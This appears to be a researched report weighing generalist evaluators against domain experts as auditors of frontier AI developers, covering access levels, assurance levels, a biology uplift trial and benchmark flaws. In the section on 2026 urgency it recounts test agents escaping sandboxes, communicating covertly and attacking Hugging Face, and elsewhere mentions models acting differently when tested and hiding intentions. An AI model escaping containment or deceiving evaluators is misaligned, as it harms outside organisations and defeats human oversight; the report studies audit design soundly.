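# Who should audit frontier AI developers: generalist evaluators or domain experts

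## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is, and who does it today

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. One claim might be that a model cannot help a beginner make a dangerous virus, or that managers followed their own rules before they released a model. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public have an interest in whether such claims are true, but hardly any of them can verify them.

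Developers publish accounts of their own safety work, but much of the evidence behind those accounts is confidential, and interpreting it takes expertise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give this as a reason why publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits, in January 2026 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

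A generalist evaluator is an outside auditor skilled at testing AI models or examining organisations across many kinds of risk. A domain expert has hands-on knowledge of one field in which a risk arises, such as virology, network security or the training of large models. The question of which should audit frontier AI developers became a practical one in 2026, when developers began to give outsiders access.

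### Evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A tester might ask the model several hundred questions about laboratory technique, or let it act freely on a simulated computer network, and score the results. These scores don't measure how well the company that owns the model handles it.

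An audit also covers the company. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor will usually want evaluations as evidence, along with documents and interviews.

Certification is narrower than an audit. A certifier attests that a product or an organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period, and buyers learn to look for the mark. This works for electrical goods because they have established standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that the field had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. In a government inspection, officials have legal powers to enter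 premises, demand records and punish refusal. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models, but these tests are not inspections because developers take part voluntarily.

Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party check, a company examines itself, as frontier AI developers do before a release. In a second-party check, the examiner is a customer or business partner, which has its own stake in the result. In a third-party check, the examiner is outside the transaction. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each was an outsider to the other but also a direct competitor.

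The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides third-party assessments into those that apply independent methods and "confirmatory" ones, in which the assessor examines how the developer ran its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Someone good at building a new test of hacking ability may be poor at judging whether somebody else's test was sound, and vice versa.

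By outside assessment, developers have usually meant testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing, under the fuller definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. There were only scattered one-off tests, mostly of models and rarely of companies.

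### What an auditor may examine

The possible subjects of an audit fall under five heads:

- The capabilities of the models, above all those that would matter in the wrong hands, such as writing working attack code.
- The safeguards around them: training that makes a model refuse certain requests, filters on what goes in and comes out, and monitoring of users.
- Information security, and in particular whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief with the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards.
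- Internal use. Companies put models to work on their own research before the public sees them, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product has.
- Decisions under the developer's own safety framework, the policy in which a company says what precautions it will take once its models reach certain thresholds.

An example of the last of these is from November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, checked part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A test score alone could not settle that, because the threshold is written in a company policy and someone has to judge whether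 the models have met it. METR worked from a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about each part and still wrong about the risk. They call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find the flagship product well controlled but never learn of an internal model with fewer restrictions. The version tested might differ from the version in use because an engineer has since connected a new tool or loosened a filter. Or the public interface might be secure while the computers that store the weights are not. METR came to a similar view after a 2026 exercise that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a company as a much more promising way to address the risk that models pursue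 unintended aims than assessment of one model on the day of its release.

### Levels of access

An audit requires access to the model, which the developer can grant at different levels. With black-box access, the shallowest level, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a paying customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the internals. White-box access lets the auditor read the model's weights and internal activity, and alter the model with further training. It also helps to have a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Without it, an auditor who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

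Access to a company also varies in depth. It can include training data, records of how the company allocated computing power, incident reports, minutes of decisions, and staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, explained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing.

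At the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only black-box access. The largest change since then came in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. METR, a generalist evaluator, is currently the only one in the top tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, is in the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews.

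Evaluators can also keep their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise tune its model to them. MINT Research reports that in a pilot AVERI ran with Google DeepMind, the evaluator's test prompts stayed hidden from Google, and that the Google researchers involved expected this to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

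Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust if one auditor had three weeks and only a customer's access, while the other had a year and full access to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale to show this difference, with steps called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | Rough cost |
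|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; safety documents and decision records; staff across several departments | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
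| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

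The paper describes the costs as having "very high uncertainty". The main dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying and looks for error and sloppiness. From AAL-3 on, the auditor tries to rule out lying, though only AAL-4 should satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as achievable within about six months. It gave 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and AAL-4 if serious investment began soon.

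This proposal comes from within the field, and its writers include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get some of the work. It is still the most detailed scale available. Under the proposal, a single evaluation organisation or a small team is enough for AAL-1, while AAL-2 would have a lead auditor who may need subcontractors in specialised fields such as security and biosafety.

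Some current work gets less time than even the first step calls for. SecureBio had four working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### What makes an audit good

Accounting research has a definition of audit quality that carries over well. In a 1981 paper on the size of audit firms, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out, with "breach" widened to any problem:

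audit quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Audit quality is the chance that an auditor finds a flaw multiplied by the chance that she reports it, so a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for the other. Suppose a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw. A brilliant auditor finds such flaws nine times in ten, but she depends on the developer for future work and reports only half of what she finds. Her audit quality is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A middling auditor finds such flaws half the time and always reports them, so her audit quality is 0.5 and she is the slightly better hire. If the brilliant auditor reported two-thirds of what she found, her audit quality would be 0.6 and she would be the better hire.

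Competence mainly affects the first factor. An auditor who does not know how to get a model to show its full ability, or what a dangerous laboratory protocol looks like, will miss things. Independence mainly affects the second. It means having no ties that would give an auditor a reason to find or report less than the evidence shows. Each can also affect the other factor. An auditor who would rather not find a problem may look less hard, and one who is unsure of the subject may drop a correct finding when the company's engineers push back.

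Limited access and time also restrict what even an able auditor can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site when they investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

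Public audit reports can be incomplete. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### The present auditors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, and increasingly assesses the risk management of whole companies. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit lab led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt,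 studies model behaviour; in August 2026 it reported that models act somewhat differently depending on who they infer they are talking to. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

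Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, Brundage and colleagues report. Accounting and consulting firms have entered the field more recently. In September 2026, Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, became the first firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

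The sector is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, probably the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), so the six people it placed at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its workforce. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people and will stay for four months.

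Funding for auditors has begun to grow faster than their staff. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of professional tasks, raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, but Barnes has said that it struggles to hire and that talent is the constraint. If she is right, more funding will not quickly produce more competent auditors.

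### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The attack lasted for days and eventually involved hundreds of agents. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and had got into outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* summarises.

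All this happened during testing, inside the companies' own operations. Until then, evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before release, and under that arrangement they would have seen none of it. That is a large part of the case for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed them on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the largest American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

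On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they assess the alignment of models, the monitoring of training and the company's own safety evaluations. Several safety researchers told NPR that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. All four assessors specialise in AI systems, and none focuses mainly on biosecurity or network security.

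## What makes an evaluator a generalist or a domain expert

People who argue about generalists and domain experts often have different skills in mind. By "generalist", one person means an accountant who can scrutinize a company's records, and another means a machine-learning researcher who can break a model's safeguards. The labels "generalist" and "domain expert" cover three kinds of competence, and an auditor can have any one of them without the others.

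### The three kinds of competence

Audit-process competence is skill in gathering evidence, testing internal controls (the procedures a company uses to make sure staff follow its rules), documenting the work and reaching a defensible opinion. Suppose a developer claims to test every model for biological risk before release, but has released one without testing it. A virologist and an expert model tester examine the test, rerun it and get the same score. They ask the developer for records of past tests and find them in order, but miss the untested model because it has no record. A trained auditor would have started with a list of releases from another source, such as server logs, and looked for a test to match each one, which is a step that neither virology nor machine learning teaches.

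AI evaluation competence is skill in designing and running tests of AI models and interpreting the results. Much of it is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Suppose a virologist writes excellent questions and an auditor makes sure the team records every answer, but the team asks each question only once, cuts the answers off after a few lines and gives the model no search tool. The model does badly, and the team wrongly concludes that it knows little virology, when it would have passed with ten attempts and a search tool.

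Subtler errors turn up when outsiders rerun a developer's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), results can shift with small changes in a prompt's wording or in the setting that controls how random the answers are, and scoring methods can carry unnoticed biases. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a larger system to several agents adds sources of variance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

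Hazard-domain competence is knowledge of the field in which a harm would occur and of what it takes to cause or prevent that harm. Suppose a team runs and documents a biology test flawlessly, then reports that the model is dangerous because it got 95% of the questions right. A virologist would see that any good student could do the same, and that beginners fail at laboratory work, which the test didn't measure. A test can also understate the danger, when a model does poorly on textbook questions but is good at explaining why an experiment failed. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem in cybersecurity. In "capture the flag" exercises, a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, and a high score may reflect skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

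Many accounts of the field cover only two of these. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes expertise as split between a community that understands assurance and one that understands how AI systems fail. But in the same piece, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes a carmaker that feared its AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark existed for that, so her firm had to help invent a test. She says such work takes "a lot of domain expertise", and that the same product may need a very different test if its users are under 18.

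### The labels are relative

Whether an evaluator counts as a generalist or a specialist depends on the field it is compared with. METR is a specialist to an accountant, because its staff test a kind of software that few auditors have ever examined, for behaviour that few companies have had to worry about. A virologist would consider it a generalist, since it knows how to test models but would need her help to interpret a biology score. If a generalist is anyone who examines organisations across many kinds of risk, a large accounting firm is one too, though it shares few skills with METR.

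*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* shows how few. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) rates six kinds of firm that might check whether a developer keeps to its own safety framework. Four of them are relevant here:

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management expertise | Compliance review expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
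| AI evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research | High | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium |

None of the six kinds of firm rates high on all three criteria. The ratings are judgements made in May 2025. AI evaluation firms rated low on compliance review because they had no experience of it, but METR has since reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, so that rating looks out of date, at least for METR. The comparison also has no column for biology or any other hazard. That is reasonable when the question is whether a company followed its own rules, but a virologist would have almost nothing to offer on these criteria.

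### What third parties add

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, recognises three uses for outsiders: confirmatory assessments, tests by independent methods, and supplementation, in which they provide skills and staff the developer lacks. The Forum says that specialised domain expertise is the most common form of supplementation. An expert in this role designs tests for the developer's internal use and does not judge its claims. A biologist could therefore work on a frontier model for months without auditing anything, so a developer that mentions the biologists it consulted has not shown that any of them checked its conclusions.

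The Forum nearly always asks for a mixture of skills from outsiders who do check a developer's work. Those who rerun the developer's tests or review their design should know both AI systems and the hazard in question. A reviewer of the whole argument for a model's safety needs domain knowledge and practice with structured safety arguments to notice, for instance, when a company treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Even attacks on a model's safeguards can depend on specialist knowledge. For example, a chemist may get a request past a filter by writing a compound in an alternative notation.

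The Forum says that few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and that the field would need dedicated training to produce more of them. As an industry body, it has some reason to favour strict requirements, since few outsiders could then meet them. But Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than developers now accept, propose similar requirements. They want auditors to have, at a minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further domain expertise for specialised subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

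### Is training large models a domain of its own?

For some risks, experience training large models is a form of hazard-domain competence, which means knowing what it takes to cause or prevent a harm. When the harm is a model that pursues aims its developer never intended, the cause lies largely in training. Suppose a developer catches its model lying to testers and trains it to stop, and a model tester reruns the test and confirms that the lies are gone. Someone who has trained large models will want to know whether the new training removed the tendency to lie or only taught the model to behave in situations that resemble the test. The second possibility is realistic, because adversarial testing has shown, according to the Frontier Model Forum, that behavioural training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful capabilities within reach. This knowledge of training is distinct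 from AI evaluation competence, since someone can be very good at testing models without ever having trained a large one. It matters much less for assessing what a model could teach a novice about viruses.

If training AI models counts as a domain, the developers' own engineers have a strong claim to be its leading experts. Only a few companies do the largest training runs, and they keep their methods private. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most frontier AI safety expertise is inside the companies that build the models. An academic who trains small models has the same kind of knowledge, but may never have dealt with the problems that appear at scale.

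The engineers who build a model know more than anyone else about how they made it, but that may not be enough to tell whether it is safe, which is what an auditor most wants to know. AI companies themselves told NPR that evaluation science is far from being able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

Training also differs from other hazard domains in where its experts work. Most virologists and network security specialists have never worked for an AI developer, so an auditor can usually find a leading one without ties to the company. But most of the best people on training large models work for the company under audit, used to work there, or work for a competitor. Relying on domain experts therefore makes independence a much bigger problem in audits for misaligned behaviour than in audits for biological misuse.

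### Doing the work and judging the work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise that bear on how much of a field an auditor needs to master. They introduced the distinction in a 2002 paper and developed it in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as a virologist's ability to grow a virus. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the work fluently and judge it well without being able to do it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time.

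After decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, Collins tested himself against a physicist in the field. Both answered the same questions about it, and nine researchers read the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

Much of an audit calls only for interactional expertise in the hazard domain. An auditor has to ask a company's biologists why they set a threshold where they did, follow the answer and notice when it is evasive, but she doesn't have to know how to grow viruses. Testing requires practical skill, because somebody has to elicit the model's abilities or attack its safeguards, and a person who can only talk about doing so will get poor results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. An audit team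 therefore needs contributory expertise in both AI evaluation and auditing. In biology, interactional expertise is often enough to review an existing test, but writing a new one takes somebody with laboratory experience.

Interactional expertise comes from conversation with practitioners, so it tends to include their opinions. This is a bigger problem for auditors than for sociologists. Collins learned from physicists who had no reason to mislead him. An auditor who learns about training from a developer's engineers will pick up their beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and may find their safety argument convincing for that reason alone. She could get a second opinion on virology from a university, but she has few places to get one on frontier training.

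### Four hard cases

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, is a domain expert in security but may be new to AI agents. She could work almost alone on whether a thief could steal a model's weights, because the target is a company network and her ordinary skills carry over. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing as an established trade that auditors can draw on. They add that AI also brings security risks of its own, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples in a model's training data, and that a lead auditor must make sure no risk is missed between the two areas. She would need more help testing how well a model can attack networks. She can judge whether a simulated network resembles a real one, but she may not know how to get the best performance out of an agent or how many runs she needs for a meaningful result. She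 would also have been useful before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, because keeping software inside a closed network is a security problem.

A biosecurity scientist who has never tested a model can write the questions, grade the answers and say which steps an amateur would fail at. She will spot a fatal mistake in a fluent protocol that might impress a model tester. Without a model tester's help, however, she might type in a dangerous request, get a refusal and conclude that the model lacks the ability. An audit of biological risk needs her expertise, but she cannot carry out the audit alone.

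When an accounting firm has a machine-learning team, a client can't infer much from the firm's label about the people who will do the work. The Big Four all have responsible AI teams, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that these teams don't usually focus on frontier models, and cites research suggesting that the quality of a Big Four audit may depend on the individual partner. A client should therefore ask who will be on the team and who will sign the opinion. A partner who can't follow her machine-learning staff's work can't tell when a question is beyond their expertise. If she can follow it, the firm has two of the three competences, but it would still have to bring in a virologist for a question about viruses.

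**A former laboratory employee** who has trained frontier models has the contributory expertise that outsiders mostly lack. She also knows which records exist and whom to ask for them. The field already relies on former insiders, including the founders of METR and AVERI, who both came from OpenAI.

Her ties to the company are the obvious problem. She may have friends there and may still own shares, which are hard to sell quickly while a company is private. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, does not cover recent employment or pending job offers. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but they also note that AI capabilities change within months. By the time a cooling-off period had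 loosened her ties, her knowledge of how the company trains its models might be out of date.

### Which question needs which competence

Whether someone is the right expert depends on what the audit asks. Six questions that a frontier AI audit might cover need the three competences in very different proportions:

| Audit question | Audit-process competence | AI evaluation competence | Hazard-domain competence |
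|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer comply with its safety framework? | The main need: tracing decisions, choosing samples, interviewing staff | Judging whether the tests behind each decision were sound | Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as one for biological risk |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Checking that staff follow the access rules in practice | Little, unless AI agents can reach the systems that hold the weights | The main need: network and hardware security, and disloyal insiders |
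| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Confirming that the tested version is the one in use | Elicitation, with safeguards both on and off | Virology and laboratory practice: which steps stop a novice |
| Could the model carry out serious cyberattacks? | Confirming that the developer disclosed all its test runs | Running agents at full ability, many times over | Offensive security: whether the test resembles a real target |
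| Does the model pursue aims that its developer did not intend? | Getting incident reports and training records, and checking that they are complete | Tests that the model does not recognise as tests | How developers train large models |
| Does the product harm users' mental health? | Sampling complaints and usage data | Long simulated conversations, in which harm can build up slowly | Clinical psychology and psychiatry |

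With some help, an experienced auditor could do most of the work in the compliance row, and a security firm could do most of the work in the row on stolen weights. The two rows on dangerous capabilities need a model tester and a domain expert about equally, and neither can check the other's work without some interactional expertise in the other's field. In the row on unintended aims, the hazard-domain experts are the developers' own engineers.

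Auditing frontier AI may require domain experts whom few people would think of, such as psychiatrists. A panel of virologists and penetration testers would lack the expertise to recognise that a chatbot was feeding a user's delusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the group's guidelines call for skills in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic risk, and the group says they may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That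 Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues do include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover.

The Center for Democracy and Technology also wants auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies, which is a job for someone who knows organisations. An auditor who finds that a company rewards staff for the hours users spend with its chatbot learns something about the mental-health risk that testing the model would not reveal. Even a team with every skill can achieve little if the audit's scope is too narrow. The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change what employers did.

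Few people could cover a whole row of the table alone. *Expected AI expertise for external assessors*, from the information security certifier HITRUST, requires the members of an assessment team to have all the listed skills between them, but no single assessor needs every one.

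## The case for domain experts

People who want specialists to lead frontier AI audits usually argue from what an auditor would miss without them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a model's ability is dangerous depends on facts about the field in which the harm would occur.
2. An auditor who doesn't know those facts has to rely on the developer's account of them.
3. An auditor who relies on the developer's account is less likely to discover a problem.
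4. Experts who know the facts exist, and their judgement is reliable.

If all four are true, domain experts raise the first factor in audit quality, the probability of discovering a problem. They do not raise the probability of reporting it, and their financial ties to developers may lower it. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, holds a strong version of the view. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands.

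### A laboratory trial of AI help for beginners

By 2025 the leading models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put beginners in a laboratory to test whether those scores meant that a beginner with a chatbot could build a virus.

Their randomised controlled trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

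The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, which the researchers had registered in advance as their main result, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

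Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added an analysis they had not planned, pooling all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each possible size of effect is. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have hindered the beginners slightly or helped them a good deal, but it probably didn't triple their chances. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

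All of this concerns models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. More capable models have since replaced them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An auditor today could therefore reuse the trial's design but not its numbers.

The trial is good evidence for the first premise. The models' scores were real but a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the models' help. To foresee that, an auditor would have needed to know where beginners go wrong in a laboratory, which takes knowledge of biology rather than AI.

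### What the scientists had to decide

Designing the trial required decisions that only people with laboratory experience could make well. The designers had to choose harmless tasks as hard as the dangerous ones, and keep the tasks unconnected so that nobody could combine the products into something harmful. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and an inventory that included useless materials, since a real beginner would have to work out what to use. They left out buying the materials and setting up the laboratory, steps that would have made the work harder.

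They also had to define success, and they changed the definition as they went. On the second day, when few participants could pass the test on measuring small volumes of liquid, they added an easier standard that let people move on. They lowered the amount of DNA required because the purification kit could not hold the original amount. After the trial ended, but before they knew which group had produced which sample, they cut the required yield of virus to a fifth. The small quantities of DNA they had supplied made the original yield unrealistic, so they matched the new one to what their own staff had achieved.

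An auditor trained in audit but not in biology can confirm that the researchers made that last change before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to suit the result they wanted. But she can't tell whether the lower yield still means that a participant succeeded in making the virus, so she would have to ask someone who has made one.

A written benchmark could not have replaced the trial. Experts write the questions for such tests in expert terms, while a beginner often doesn't know what to ask and can't recognise a bad answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy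 from a video than from text. In the cell-growing task, participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

The trial is weaker evidence that domain experts should be in charge. One of its two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR, a generalist evaluator. An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups, and specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design. The trial needed the biologists, but its result would have been much less convincing without the others.

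### Other sources than the developer

An auditor who knows no virology can check the developer's claims against published trials, or hire a virologist for a week. The second premise is therefore true only of an audit that has no access to outside expertise. It can be weakened to say that someone on the audit must know the field well enough to question the developer's account, though that person need not lead.

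A generalist may not know when to ask an expert. Suppose a developer cites the trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence that its new model gives beginners no real advantage. A generalist with sound statistics will object that nine successes can't support that claim, and that the trial used older models. A biologist may point out that the beginners struggled most where they needed correct DNA sequences, and that newer AI tools built for biology make far fewer errors of that sort. She would want to know whether the developer's model can use such tools. The generalist might never think to ask a virologist about this, because nothing in the developer's report raises the question.

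### Errors in tests that experts wrote or checked

If relying on a developer's account makes people less likely to discover problems, those who check the account themselves should find problems that others missed. Two widely used tests of AI models, which developers partly relied on to support claims about their models, show that this can happen on a large scale.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all of them. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through the set. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The hardest problems were hardly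 more reliable than the rest, with 19 of 50 needing correction or removal.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix faults in real software, using automated tests to check each fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the automated tests rejected correct fixes over details the task had not specified, such as the name of a function. The 138 were not a random sample, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 16% of the set is flawed.

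OpenAI advised developers to switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that test too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its advice, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Specialists wrote every FrontierMath problem and checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, but errors still got in, so their expertise alone was not enough. The later reviewers had much the same expertise but a better method. The SWE-bench Verified auditors started with tasks that a strong model kept failing, because those tasks might be faulty, and assigned twice as many engineers to each. Knowing to start with those tasks takes competence in AI evaluation.

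OpenAI also found problems that could not be detected just by reading the tasks. All the frontier models it examined had seen some of the tasks during training, and could reproduce the original human fix or details of the task description from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. Auditing such tasks takes a model tester to find out whether a model has seen the answers, as well as a software engineer to judge whether the tasks are fair.

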